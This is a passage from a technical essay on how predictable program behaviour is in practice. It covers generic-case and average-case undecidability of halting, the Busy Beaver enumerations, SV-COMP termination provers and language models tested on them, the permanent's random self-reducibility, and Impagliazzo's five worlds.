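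We can also make hard instances common. In *Universality and Almost Decidability*, Calude and Desfontaines (2015) start with any universal language and number its programs. In their new language, every odd number stands for program 1, every number divisible by 2 but not by 4 stands for program 2, every number divisible by 4 but not by 8 stands for program 3, and so on, so copies of program m make up 1/2^m of all numbers. A generic set must include a copy of every program, because a set with no copy of program m would lack that share of the numbers. If a predictor were never wrong and answered on a generic set, we could find out whether program m halts by running the predictor on all the copies of m in parallel until it answered for one of them. This would solve the halting problem, so no such predictor exists for this language.

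Both invented languages can express every program, so a language's expressive power does not determine how common hard-to-predict programs are. The number of copies of each program matters more. Suppose a predictor is never wrong but sometimes gives no answer. If the share of programs it leaves unanswered is smaller than the share made up of copies of some program, it must answer correctly for at least one copy, and that answer applies to all of them.

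This reasoning also limits every predictor for ordinary Turing machines, including the one that waits for machines to fall off. For any n larger than m, we can make n-state copies of an m-state machine by keeping its 2m rules and adding states that it never reaches, with any rules we like. These copies make up a share of 1/(4(n + 1))^(2m) of all n-state programs, which shrinks much more slowly than an exponential as n grows. If the predictor's share of failures shrank exponentially, it would eventually fall below the share of copies, and the predictor would have to answer for at least one of them. Rybalov proved in 2007 that no algorithm decides halting on a strongly generic set, and the result holds for both kinds of tape. *Generic complexity of undecidable problems* (Myasnikov and Rybalov, 2008) proves a version of Rice's theorem for strongly generic sets. *Generically undecidable and hard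 problems* (Rybalov, 2024) generalises the method of making copies and constructs a decidable problem that no algorithm solves generically in polynomial time.

### Copies of the contrarian program

If the copies of each program keep at least a fixed share of the total as programs grow, the diagonal argument gives any halting predictor a minimum error rate. In Valmari's proof, T is a predictor that always returns yes or no, and C is the contrarian program built from it. Let C′ be any copy of C, meaning a program that halts on exactly the same inputs. Given the text of C′, C runs T to predict whether C′ halts on its own text, then does the opposite. C′ halts on this input exactly when C does, so T's prediction about C′ is wrong. T is therefore wrong about every copy of C, and these copies make up at least a fixed share of the programs of every large size.

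This floor depends on the predictor, since each predictor has its own contrarian program, and some of these programs may have few copies. Valmari describes a 2005 proof by Köhler, Schindelhauer and Ziegler that, for similar languages, every predictor's error rate exceeds the same positive constant at infinitely many sizes if we ask about programs together with their inputs. They also showed that for any positive error rate, some predictor does at least that well at infinitely many other sizes. A good predictor's error rate therefore keeps rising and falling as the size grows.

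Patching a predictor one case at a time, as described earlier, doesn't remove the floor, because a finite number of patches doesn't change the share of failures among large programs. We could patch infinitely many cases at once, for example by extending the predictor to detect copies of C that differ only in their unused parts, but the new predictor would have a new contrarian program, with copies of its own.

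Copies don't always produce hard instances. Suppose a language ignores everything after the end of a program. Most long programs then consist of a short program followed by ignored text. If programs receive no input, a table of answers for short programs covers nearly all programs of every size, and Valmari proves that the failure rate can be as low as we like at all sizes. But if each program runs on its own text, the ignored text becomes part of the input, so the same short program may behave differently from one copy to the next. Every predictor then fails on at least a fixed share of programs at infinitely many sizes.

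The computer scientist Nancy Lynch had already found in 1974 that the share of hard instances depends on how we number programs. With one numbering, it approaches 1 for every abstaining predictor. With another, some abstaining predictor brings it close to 0, and with a third it swings between the two. Lynch then excluded numberings that waste space. Valmari applies her result for the remaining numberings to programming languages and concludes that every abstaining predictor fails on at least a fixed share of instances at all large enough sizes. This minimum share is the same for every predictor.

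### An error floor from Kolmogorov complexity

In *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015) give simpler proofs of such results using Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. Most million-bit strings have a complexity of about a million bits because no program much shorter than the string can print them.

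The exact value depends on the programming language. A language is optimal if its shortest program for any string is at most a fixed number of bits longer than the shortest one in any other language. That number may depend on the other language but not on the string. SpaciousC++ isn't optimal, because its programs have to be about twice as long as their C++ versions. The numbering by powers of 2 isn't optimal either, because the smallest copy of program m is number 2^(m−1).

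Consider programs that take no input, written as strings of bits in an optimal language. For an algorithm A that tries to decide halting, the error rate at size n is the share of all strings of length at most n on which A gives a wrong answer or none at all. Bienvenu and colleagues prove three results about it:

- For every algorithm, there is a positive number that its error rate stays above at all large sizes.
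- There is one positive number, the same for all algorithms, that each algorithm's error rate comes arbitrarily close to or exceeds at infinitely many sizes.
- For any positive number, some algorithm's error rate comes arbitrarily close to or falls below it at infinitely many sizes.

The proof of the floor for each algorithm uses H_n, the number of programs of length at most n that halt. It shows that a good predictor would let us describe H_n more briefly than is possible:

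1. Suppose we know n and H_n. We can run all programs of length at most n in parallel until H_n of them have halted. The others will never halt, so we now have every output that a program of this length can produce.
2. We can then find a string that isn't among these outputs. No program of length at most n prints it, so its complexity is greater than n. But we have just computed it from n and H_n. Even for someone who knows n, a description of H_n must therefore take about n bits, give or take a constant.
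3. Now suppose that A fails on at most 2^(n−d) of the strings of length at most n. We run A on all of them in parallel until at most that many remain without an answer, and count the answers of "halts". This count differs from H_n by at most a small multiple of 2^(n−d), so we can write down the difference in about n − d bits.
4. These bits, together with the text of A and a few bits to specify d, describe H_n. Since any description needs about n bits, d can't be much larger than the length of A. The error rate, which is about 1/2^d, therefore can't fall below a positive number that depends on A.

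Tossing coins doesn't help the predictor, because Bienvenu and colleagues prove that both floors also apply to algorithms that use randomness.

An algorithm can predict well at infinitely many sizes if it is given a rough value for the share of programs that halt. This share has no limit as the size grows, but there is a highest level that it keeps returning to. Given a number r just below that level, the algorithm can find sizes at which more than a share r of the programs halt by running them until that many have halted. At such a size, it waits until a share r has halted and predicts that the rest run forever. Only a small share of these predictions can be wrong, because the share that halts is never much above r at large sizes. A suitable r exists, although we may have no way to compute it.

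The floors on the error rate may be extremely low. In the proof for a single algorithm A, each extra bit in A's text roughly halves the floor, so if the text is 1,000 bits long, the proof rules out only error rates below roughly one in 2^1000. This fits with the lookup table, which also becomes more accurate as it gets longer. The floor for all algorithms doesn't shrink this way, but it applies to each algorithm only at certain sizes, and its value depends on the language.

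Valmari's results for C++ show how small such a constant can be. They concern pairs of a C++ program without comments and an input file that may contain any characters, run on a computer with unlimited memory. For every abstaining predictor, hard instances make up at least a fixed share of these pairs at infinitely many sizes. The proof constructs a program P that finds a predictor's code, runs it and does the opposite of what it predicts. The guaranteed share is about 1/256^(L+1), where L is the length of P in characters. Even if P had only 500 characters, this would be less than one in 10^1200. A predictor whose hard instances made up only that share would be as good as perfect in practice, but the true share may be much larger, since the proof gives only a lower limit.

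### Programs that stop quickly or never

Hard instances might also be rare if most programs that halt do so early. We could then run a program for a while and, if it was still running, predict that it would never halt. Cristian Calude and Michael Stay argued for this view in 2008. As Valmari describes their approach, each possible running time has a weight, and long times have little weight in total. For every k, the share of halting programs that are still running after k + c steps is less than 1/2^k, where c is a computable constant. Valmari points out that this follows directly from the weights, because all times longer than k + c together have less than 1/2^k of the total weight.

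Calude and Desfontaines make a related argument in *Anytime Algorithms for Non-Ending Computations* (2014), using Kolmogorov complexity. If a program runs for a long time and then halts, the number of steps it took has an unusually short description. Suppose a 1,000-bit program halts after T steps, where T has 2,000 binary digits. The instruction "run this program and count its steps" then describes T in about 1,000 bits. Only about one in 2^1000 numbers of that length has such a short description. Most numbers of that length therefore can't be the halting time of a 1,000-bit program. If we treat the halting time as a number drawn at random, such a late halt seems extremely unlikely.

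But running times aren't random numbers, because the program determines them. If we instead choose a program at random in an optimal language, waiting doesn't work nearly as well. Suppose we compute a time limit from each program's length, run the program for that long and, if it is still running, predict that it will never halt. This is an algorithm, so the common floor on errors applies to it. Its only errors are programs that halt after the time limit. At infinitely many sizes, such programs therefore make up a share of all programs that is close to or above a fixed positive number, however long the limit. Bienvenu and colleagues express the necessary waiting time in terms of the busy beaver function, which gives the longest running time of any halting program of a given size and grows faster than any computable function.

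The two views differ in what they treat as random. We can't learn from either view how long the programs people actually write tend to run, or how large programs must be before the theorems matter. Researchers have classified programs for very small machines one by one.

### From random programs to a model's inputs

Almost all strings of 100 letters and spaces are gibberish, and only a tiny share are requests that anyone would send to a language model. A predictor's accuracy over all strings therefore doesn't determine its accuracy on real requests. It could be right about almost every string and still be wrong about every real request, and even a predictor that fails on half of all strings could be right about every real request. Hamkins and Miasnikov show that we can rewrite any undecidable problem so that all of its difficulty lies in a set of density zero, so we can learn little about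 difficulty from density. Miasnikov and Ushakov accordingly treat the probability distribution as "an essential part of the problem".

The theorems also concern random programs, while self-prediction concerns a single system given different inputs. This difference disappears if the system is universal, such as an AI agent that runs any code it receives without limits, because choosing a random input then amounts to choosing a random program. A model that always stops after a limited number of words is not universal in this sense, and predicting whether it halts is trivial.

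Even for the universal agent, the share of hard instances would depend on the format of its inputs. Suppose it runs any request that is valid code and returns an error message otherwise. Almost every random string would produce the error message, so the agent's behaviour would be generically easy to predict, for the same trivial reason as in SpaciousC++. All the hard instances would be requests that are valid code, and a programmer might send mostly valid code.

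The proofs suggest where to look for hard instances. Valmari's are copies of a program that runs the predictor and then does the opposite of what it predicts. More generally, a floor on the predictor's failure rate requires programs whose behaviour depends on computations with no time limit, and enough copies of them that their share of the inputs does not fall to zero. A developer could check how often, if ever, such cases occur in a system's inputs, but this requires data about real use.

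In one respect the lookup table is closer to practice, since it allows for some inputs being much more common than others. But most chatbot users phrase requests in their own words, so a table of past requests would rarely contain the next one. A useful predictor has to generalise to new requests. Its success depends on regularities in the model's behaviour, which neither the table nor the density theorems take into account.

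## How often halting is decided in practice

The density theorems concern random programs whose size grows without limit, but most programs that people care about are neither random nor enormous. Two collections of actual programs give more direct evidence of how often people and software decide halting. One is a set of very small Turing machines that researchers have classified one by one, and the other is a set of C programs from a contest for code-analysis software.

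### Every five-state machine

In 1962, the mathematician Tibor Radó defined S(n) as the largest number of steps that an n-state Turing machine with the symbols 0 and 1 can take before halting, if it starts on a tape of 0s. Mathematicians call the search for the values of S(n) the Busy Beaver problem.

Anyone who knew S(n) could decide halting for every n-state machine that starts on this tape by running it for S(n) steps. If it was still going after that, it would never stop. So no program can compute S(n) for every n, but mathematicians can prove individual values. By 1983 they had shown that S(1) to S(4) are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. The following year, Allen Brady, who had proved the value of S(4), predicted that nobody would ever prove that S(5) equals this number.

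An online collaboration, most of whose contributors have no academic post, proved the fifth Busy Beaver value in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains the proof. A five-state machine has ten rules. Each rule has 20 possible forms or may be missing, in which case the machine halts when it reaches that rule. This gives 21^10 machines, or about 16.7 trillion, but many differ only in rules they never use or in the names of their states. To avoid this repetition, the collaboration's program starts with a machine that has no rules. Whenever a machine reaches a missing rule, the program creates a new machine for each useful way of filling it in, which reduces the total to 181,385,789 machines.

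Each machine then goes through a series of deciders. A decider here is an abstaining predictor, so it may return "unknown". The table simplifies the order slightly, because the proof runs some deciders more than once.

| Method | Machines decided | Machines left |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation and loop detection | 175,373,810 | 6,011,979 |
| Closed sets described by short strings | 6,005,142 | 6,837 |
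| Closed sets described by repeated words | 6,577 | 260 |
| Closed sets described by finite automata | 40 | 220 |
| Simulation for up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 | 37 |
| Individual proofs | 13 | 24 |
| Reduction to a machine already decided | 24 | 0 |

Loop detection finds machines that return to an earlier configuration or repeat one further along the tape, such as a machine that keeps moving right and writing the same pattern.

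The closed-set methods look for a description that fits the machine's starting configuration and still fits after any step. If no halting configuration fits the description, the machine never halts. For example, suppose a machine can halt only by reading a 0 in state E. If the description guarantees that the machine always reads a 1 when it is in state E, it cannot halt. The deciders differ in the kinds of description they try.

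The 13 machines that needed individual proofs were all either among the 43 that a program by Georgi Georgiev, known online as Skelet, left undecided in 2003, or among those he claimed to have solved by hand. Skelet #1 enters a loop, but only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps. The formal proof that Skelet #17 never halts is almost 7,000 lines long.

The collaboration wrote the whole proof in Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. Coq also generates the list of machines and runs the deciders, so the proof can't have overlooked a machine. According to the July 2026 issue of *TMBR*, BusyBeaverWiki's monthly report, Marcelo Fornet used Anthropic's Claude to translate most of the proof into Lean, another proof checker. The translation was complete on 25 July.

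About 27% of the machines halt, nearly all of them early. Only 183 of the 48,379,894 halting machines outlasted the simulations used for loop detection. If a machine this small is still running after those simulations, it will very probably never halt.

There are only finitely many of these machines, so a table of correct answers had to exist. The achievement was finding the table and proving it correct. The diagonal argument did not prevent this, because a machine with ten rules is far too small to contain all these deciders and do the opposite of what they predict.

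A success rate of 100% would be a misleading forecast for new programs, because the collaborators kept inventing methods until no machine was left. The first two methods in the table left only about one machine in 26,500 undecided, which is more informative. In May 2024, a contributor called mxdys also tested a version of the five-state deciders on 181,851 six-state machines that earlier programs had failed to decide. The deciders settled about 80% of them.

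### Where six-state machines resist

About 33 billion six-state machines remain after the same removal of duplicates. On 30 October 2026, BusyBeaverWiki listed 608 of them as undecided, down from 1,458,704 in May 2023. This list counts machines as one if deciding whether one halts would also decide the other. When equivalent machines are counted separately, the total on BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* page is 1,303, or about one in 25 million.

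Running a machine and waiting for it to halt is a much worse strategy at this size. The longest-running six-state machine known to halt takes more steps than an exponential tower of 2s whose height is the value of another tower of 65,536 2s, so no computer could simulate it step by step. Contributors proved that it halts by finding rules that each summarise enormous numbers of steps.

The best-known undecided machine is Antihydra, which contributors discovered in June 2024. It starts with the number 8. If the current number x is even, it moves to 3x/2, and if x is odd, it moves to (3x − 1)/2. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. It also keeps a balance, which starts at zero, rises by 2 for each even number and falls by 1 for each odd number. It halts if an odd number comes up when the balance is zero, which happens if and only if the odd numbers at some point outnumber the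 even ones by more than two to one. On the machine's tape, the balance is the length of one row of 1s, and a second row represents the current number. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly at Google DeepMind, gives the exact rules.

This calculation resembles the one in the Collatz conjecture, which halves even numbers and replaces each odd number x with 3x + 1. The conjecture, still unproved, is that repeating these steps leads to 1 from every positive starting number. John Conway proved in 1972 that no program can decide, for every rule in a more general family, whether the sequence from a given number reaches 1. Antihydra is a single case, so Conway's result doesn't make it undecidable, but nobody has proved whether it halts.

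We can be almost certain of the answer, though. Suppose odd and even numbers come up like heads and tails, and let p be the chance that the balance ever falls one below its current level. This happens at once if the next number is odd. If the next number is even, the balance rises by 2 and must then fall by 3, so

p = 1/2 + p³/2.

The solution between 0 and 1 is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. The balance has passed a billion, and the chance of losing all of it is 0.618 raised to a power greater than a billion. Blanchard and colleagues put the chance that Antihydra ever halts at about 5 × 10^−224,394,395.

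An approximating predictor, which may sometimes be wrong, could therefore answer "runs forever" for Antihydra with very little risk, while an abstaining predictor that requires a proof can't answer. The count of undecided machines shows how many the best available abstaining predictor fails on, and a good approximating predictor might get far fewer wrong. Guessing is harder for one six-state machine, which the same kind of estimate gives a 3/5 chance of running forever. Blanchard and colleagues also warn that such models can fail badly, and have sometimes predicted halting with probability 1 for machines that were proved to run forever.

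The community uses the name "Cryptids" for machines like Antihydra, though contributors still disagree about the definition. By August 2026 they recognised 18 six-state Cryptids. Dos Santos and colleagues used Google's Gemini to look for more. Their system simulates a machine and compresses its tape into blocks of repeated symbols. Gemini then proposes arithmetic rules for how the blocks change, tests them against further simulation and drafts a proof. An AI agent turns the draft into a proof that Lean can check. The system found and proved exact Collatz-like rules for eleven machines that nobody had analysed in writing. These results turn each machine's halting problem into a question about arithmetic but don't answer it.

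Other AI work has decided machines outright. In August 2026, according to BusyBeaverWiki, mxdys used a language model to produce proofs for 20 six-state machines and 32 further proofs. The model also helped find settings that let existing deciders settle ten more machines. The count fell from 964 to 797 between 8 and 30 September, and BusyBeaverWiki credits AI for much of the faster progress that month. For machines with two states and five symbols, contributors used OpenAI's GPT-6 and a system called Aristotle to produce 22 proofs in Lean, which mxdys confirmed in Coq's successor, Rocq, on 3 November. This left 37 such machines undecided.

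The number of undecided machines thus depends on how much work people have put in, as well as on how hard the machines are. But this kind of progress has a limit at larger sizes. Researchers have built a 748-state machine that halts if and only if ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, contains a contradiction. Kurt Gödel's theorem implies that if ZF is consistent, it can't prove that this machine runs forever. By the end of September 2026, a contributor using GPT-6 Astra had reduced the number of states to 256 for ZFC, a slightly stronger set of axioms. Nobody knows whether there is a six-state machine whose halting these axioms can't settle.

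### Termination provers and their contest

Programmers also need to know whether ordinary software can get stuck in a loop, and a termination prover is a program that tries to find out. To prove that a loop ends, it can look for a quantity that falls with every pass and can't fall forever, such as the number of items left to process. To prove that a loop may never end, it can look for a set of states that the program can enter and never has to leave. For example, a loop that adds 2 to x as long as x is even will never end if x starts out even, because adding 2 keeps it even. The closed sets in the Busy Beaver proof rely on the same idea.

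The International Competition on Software Verification, or SV-COMP, compares such tools. In its termination category, a program may receive arbitrary values while it runs, and the tool must determine whether it stops whatever those values are. Anyone who reports that a program may run forever must also supply a witness, a graph of program states that contains an endless cycle. Separate software then checks the witness. Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, give the scoring rules:

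- A correct verdict that the program always stops earns 2 points.
- A correct verdict that it may run forever earns 1 point with a valid witness and nothing without one.
- "Unknown" earns nothing.
- A false report that a program may run forever costs 16 points.
- A false assurance that a program always stops costs 32 points.

These penalties discourage guessing. A verdict of "always stops" that is right with probability p earns 2p − 32(1 − p) points on average, so it is worth giving only if p is above about 94%.

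The 2025 winner, PROTON, scored 3,685 of a possible 4,079 points. It searches for states that a loop can repeat forever and, if it finds none, relies on checks that give high confidence that the program stops. UAutomizer came second with 3,334. It represents a program's paths as an automaton and uses a logic solver to eliminate those that can't occur. AProVE came third with 2,219.

The contest gives its four subcategories equal weight, so these scores aren't percentages of programs solved. The smallest subcategory has 34 programs and the largest has more than 1,800, so a program in the smallest affects the total more than 50 times as much as one in the largest.

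### Language models on the same programs

Sultan and colleagues tested five language models on the contest's 2,328 valid termination tasks. They mainly measured the F1 score, which is 1 only if a model identifies every program in a class and includes no others. GPT-5 scored 0.98 for programs that always stop and 0.97 for those that can run forever, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.98 and 0.96. GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't reason at length before answering, scored 0.73 and 0.49. Because about two thirds of the programs always stop, answering "stops" every time would score about 0.79 for the first class, which is better than GPT-4o did.

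Abstaining raised the models' scores substantially under the contest's rules. The researchers sampled ten answers from each model and kept the verdict only when all the definite answers agreed, returning "unknown" otherwise. GPT-5's score rose from 3,211 to 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 2,737 to 3,448, which would have put them second and third behind PROTON. The open model Qwen3-32B improved from 225 to 2,895. Disagreement between a model's answers was a useful sign that it might be wrong. The comparison with the tools isn't entirely even, because the contest limits them to 15 minutes on four processor cores and the models had no equivalent limit.

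All five models scored lower on longer programs. The programs that GPT-5 correctly judged to always stop averaged about 4,400 tokens (words or parts of words), while those it wrongly judged to always stop averaged about 13,500. Length may not be the cause, since longer programs also tend to have more variables and more complicated control flow. GPT-5 made almost no mistakes on simple loops, arrays and recursion, but failed on 15% of one group of programs that run several tasks at once.

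The models were much worse at proving their verdicts. Of the programs that GPT-5 correctly judged might run forever, only 41.4% came with a witness that passed the check. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 40.7%. GPT-5 made no formatting errors, so the checker rejected its witnesses for their content. It may have rejected some that the contest would accept, because the contest uses several checkers and Sultan and colleagues used only UAutomizer.

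The gap is smaller for short programs. On 40 of these, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a valid witness on the first attempt 80% of the time. The researchers also asked for a logical condition describing exactly which inputs make the program run forever, and Claude got this right 87% of the time. On 40 programs whose conditions involved products and squares, it was right 77% of the time. It usually went wrong by overlooking a check before the loop or finding only some of the inputs that make the program run forever.

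A correct verdict without a valid witness still counts towards typical-case accuracy. But a user cannot distinguish it from a wrong verdict that the model gives with equal confidence, and would have to rely on the model's past accuracy on similar programs.

### How the samples were chosen

Every program in the Meta study was already known to halt or not to halt. This was necessary to grade the models, but it excluded programs whose termination nobody has determined, such as one that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, which takes only a few lines of C. Most contest programs are also small and self-contained, and people wrote them to do something others could follow. Moshe Vardi's observation that real programs usually terminate for simple reasons applies particularly well to them.

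Many of the programs are also similar to one another. About a quarter belong to a group called "product-lines", which consists largely of variants of the same few programs. GPT-5 failed on only 1.3% of the programs in this group.

The contest's programs and answers are public, so models may have seen them in training. Sultan and colleagues think memorisation is unlikely to explain the results, because models did worse on longer programs and could describe the inputs that make a program run forever in a format not available online. Neither fact rules out memorisation, since longer programs are also harder to remember, and a model that remembers the verdict could still work out the inputs. Renaming variables and functions made no difference, but the researchers ran this test on a different set of programs.

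The choice of programs may also affect accuracy more than decidability does. Earlier studies found that language models did much worse than specialised solvers on satisfiability, the decidable problem of whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. Sultan and colleagues suggest this could be partly because satisfiability contests use mostly artificial problems, while SV-COMP's programs are closer to those people write. The study is therefore evidence of high accuracy on code that resembles the contest's programs, and its results may not carry over to code that nobody understands.

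The Busy Beaver machines avoid these forms of selection. The enumeration includes every machine of a given size, whether or not anyone knows if it halts, and nobody designed the machines to be understood. Yet all but a tiny share turned out to be predictable. But a six-state machine has only 12 rules and starts on an empty tape, and the enumeration counts a machine that loops immediately the same as Antihydra. It can't be used to estimate how often hard cases would arise among larger programs or among the inputs one program receives in use.

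## When worst-case hardness spreads to ordinary inputs

The halting problem is undecidable, yet people have solved it for every five-state machine, and termination provers solve it for most programs in a software contest. For some other problems, if any inputs are hard, a sizeable share of inputs must be hard. To find out whether predicting an AI system could be a problem of this kind, we need a measure of difficulty that accounts for how often each input occurs.

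### Easy on average

Leonid Levin introduced a measure of average-case hardness in 1986. It applies to distributional problems, which pair a question with a probability distribution over its inputs. Average-case complexity is the study of how hard these problems are. The same question can be easy with one distribution and hard with another.

Complexity theorists usually count an algorithm as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, explain why "easy on average" shouldn't be defined as having an algorithm whose average number of steps is polynomial. Suppose an algorithm takes n² steps on every n-bit input except one, on which it takes 2^n steps. If all 2^n inputs are equally likely, the exception adds only about one step to the average.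 On a slower kind of machine that squares every running time, the exception takes 2^(2n) steps and adds 2^n to the average. This makes the average exponential, although slow inputs are as rare as before.

Levin's definition avoids this problem. In Bogdanov and Trevisan's form, an algorithm is polynomial on average if there are a polynomial p and a constant c above zero such that, for every T, a random n-bit input takes more than T steps with probability at most p(n)/T^c. Long runs are allowed if they become rarer as they get longer, at the rate this bound requires. In the example, squaring the running times only halves c. Other versions require the algorithm to finish quickly on every input but let it give wrong answers on a small share of them, which is closer to how language models forecast their own behaviour.

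Generic-case complexity allows more slow inputs than average-case complexity does, because it excludes any set of them whose share approaches zero as n, the input length, grows. Suppose every algorithm for some problem takes at least 2^n steps on a fraction 1/n of the n-bit inputs, and the best one takes n steps on the rest. The problem is generically easy, since 1/n approaches zero. But it isn't easy on average, because Levin's condition requires the probability of such long runs to shrink exponentially.

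An algorithm can also be polynomial on average without being generically fast if we use a single distribution over inputs of all lengths, as Levin originally did. In an example from Gilman and colleagues, each n-bit string has probability 2^(−2n−1), and an algorithm takes 2^n steps on every one. It isn't generically fast because it is slow on every input, and it is polynomial on average only because long inputs are so rare. If we apply Levin's condition to each length separately, every problem that is easy on average is also generically easy.

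### The permanent

The permanent is a number calculated from a square table of numbers, or matrix. To calculate it, we choose one entry from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiply the chosen entries, and add up the products for all possible choices. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant is the same sum with some products subtracted, here ad − bc, and computers can calculate it quickly even for large matrices.

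Nobody knows a fast way to calculate the permanent of a matrix. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that calculating it is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time.

Richard Lipton pointed out in 1991 that a program that calculates the permanent of most matrices can help us calculate it for all of them. The method uses arithmetic modulo a prime p, which means keeping only the remainder after division by p. For an n × n matrix A and a prime larger than n + 1, it works as follows:

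1. Choose a matrix R whose entries are random numbers from 0 to p − 1.
2. Calculate the n + 1 matrices A + R, A + 2R, and so on up to A + (n + 1)R. Each of them, taken alone, is a completely random matrix, whatever A is.
3. Use the program to find the permanents of these matrices.
4. The permanent of A + tR is a polynomial in t of degree at most n, because each product has n factors. Its values at n + 1 points determine the whole polynomial, and its value at t = 0 is the permanent of A.

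For example, let p = 7 and let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). Its permanent is 4 + 6 = 10, which is 3 modulo 7. Suppose the random matrix R has rows (2, 5) and (1, 3). The permanents of A + R, A + 2R and A + 3R are 0, 5 and 4 modulo 7. For any polynomial of degree 2, the value at 0 is three times the value at 1, minus three times the value at 2, plus the value at 3. This gives 0 − 15 + 4 = −11, which is again 3 modulo 7.

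Suppose the program is wrong on at most one in 3(n + 1) matrices. The chance that any of its n + 1 answers is wrong is then at most a third. We can make the chance of an error as small as we like by repeating the procedure with new random matrices and taking the most common result. So if no fast program can calculate every permanent modulo p, any fast program must fail on more than one in 3(n + 1) matrices at infinitely many sizes. A problem is called random self-reducible if we can solve any instance of it by solving a few randomly chosen ones.

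The conclusion depends on the permanent being hard in the worst case, which nobody has proved for ordinary programs. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of a related statement, VP ≠ VNP, which concerns algebraic circuits. These circuits compute a polynomial using only addition and multiplication. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's version shows that circuits for the permanent must have size at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c > 0, which grows faster than any polynomial. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that the lower bounds hold for arithmetic modulo any odd prime. The best known circuits for the permanent are much larger, at about 2^n.

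The proofs therefore establish worst-case hardness only for circuits that add and multiply. An ordinary program can also examine a number's individual digits and choose its next step based on them. Lance Fortnow, who wrote the *VP ≠ VNP* post, cautions that algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary circuits and that the result doesn't imply the corresponding statement for ordinary circuits. A fast program might still calculate every permanent modulo p, and then there would be no worst-case hardness to spread to ordinary inputs.

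Lipton's method works because the permanents of A and of the random matrices are values of one low-degree polynomial. No similar relation seems to connect a language model's responses to different requests. A random string of characters is usually gibberish, and we can't use a model's responses to a few such strings to work out whether it will refuse a particular request. Predicting most inputs accurately therefore doesn't give us a way to predict the rest, and some inputs can be hard to predict without many others being hard.

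### Making a hard problem hard everywhere

Rewriting a problem can also spread its hardness. Myasnikov and Rybalov found a general procedure for this, called generic amplification. According to *Generic Case Complexity and One-Way Functions* (Myasnikov, 2008), it turns an undecidable problem into one that is undecidable on every generic set of inputs.

One simple way to do this is to give each original input many copies. Each copy of an input x consists of x with every bit written twice, then the pair 01 to mark the end, then any string of bits. If x has k bits, its copies make up 1/2^(2k+2) of all strings of any given length that is at least 2k+2. For the same reason as with the copies of programs described earlier, an algorithm that is never wrong can't answer on a generic set of these new inputs.

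This makes the problem harder in the generic sense without making it hard for most inputs. A random string has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting past its first ten pairs without an end marker or an invalid pair. A table with the answers for all 1,023 original inputs of up to nine bits therefore solves the amplified problem for about 99.9% of long strings. No program that avoids mistakes can bring the unanswered share down to zero as inputs grow, but a fixed table can make it very small.

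We can also keep the same problem and change the distribution of inputs. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi proved in 1992 that under the universal distribution, a problem is easy on average only if it is easy in the worst case. This distribution gives a string x a weight of 2^(−K(x)), where K(x) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it. Simple strings are therefore much more likely than complicated ones, and *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* describes the distribution as a rigorous form of Occam's razor.

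The proof uses the fact that an algorithm's worst input has a short description. If A is an algorithm that always finishes, its slowest n-bit input can be identified from the text of A, the number n and the phrase "the slowest n-bit input for A". This input therefore has at least some fixed probability δ among n-bit strings, however large n becomes. If A takes T steps on it, runs that long have probability at least δ, and Levin's condition can hold only if T is polynomial in n. Similarly, if A makes mistakes on a decidable problem, its first mistake at any length where it errs has a short description, so its error rate at that length is at least some fixed amount.

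In practice these limits can be extremely weak. Like the error floor for a single halting predictor, δ shrinks exponentially with the length of A's text, and a language model takes up billions of bits.

A real system's inputs also need not follow the universal distribution. No program can calculate that distribution exactly, and it gives relatively high probability to every string with a short description, even one that would take far too long to find. For example, "the slowest 1,000-bit input for A" is a short description, but finding that input might require running A on all 2^1000 candidates. Researchers therefore often study samplable distributions instead, from which a program can draw examples in polynomial time. Bogdanov and Trevisan mention an argument that any distribution occurring "in nature" should be samplable.

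*Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) describes which inputs can still be hard when a problem is easy on average for all samplable distributions. These inputs are strings whose shortest description is much shorter than any description that a program can expand quickly. The worst-case running time grows exponentially with the difference between these two lengths. Ordinary users are unlikely to come across such strings. An attacker who tries many requests and keeps those on which a predictor fails will find more hard inputs, but also has limited time.

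### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Much of the work on whether hardness spreads to ordinary inputs concerns NP. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are outside P, the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a fast algorithm for any one of them would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. One of them is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies a list of conditions that each involve three of the variables.

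In 1995, Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds that are consistent with what was then known:

- In Algorithmica, P equals NP, or NP problems are easy for practical purposes even in the worst case.
- In Heuristica, some NP problems are hard in the worst case, but all of them are easy on average for every samplable distribution. Hard instances exist, but nobody can find them quickly.
- In Pessiland, some NP problems are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions. These are functions that are easy to calculate but hard to reverse for a random input.
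- In Minicrypt, one-way functions exist but public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, doesn't.
- In Cryptomania, public-key encryption exists.

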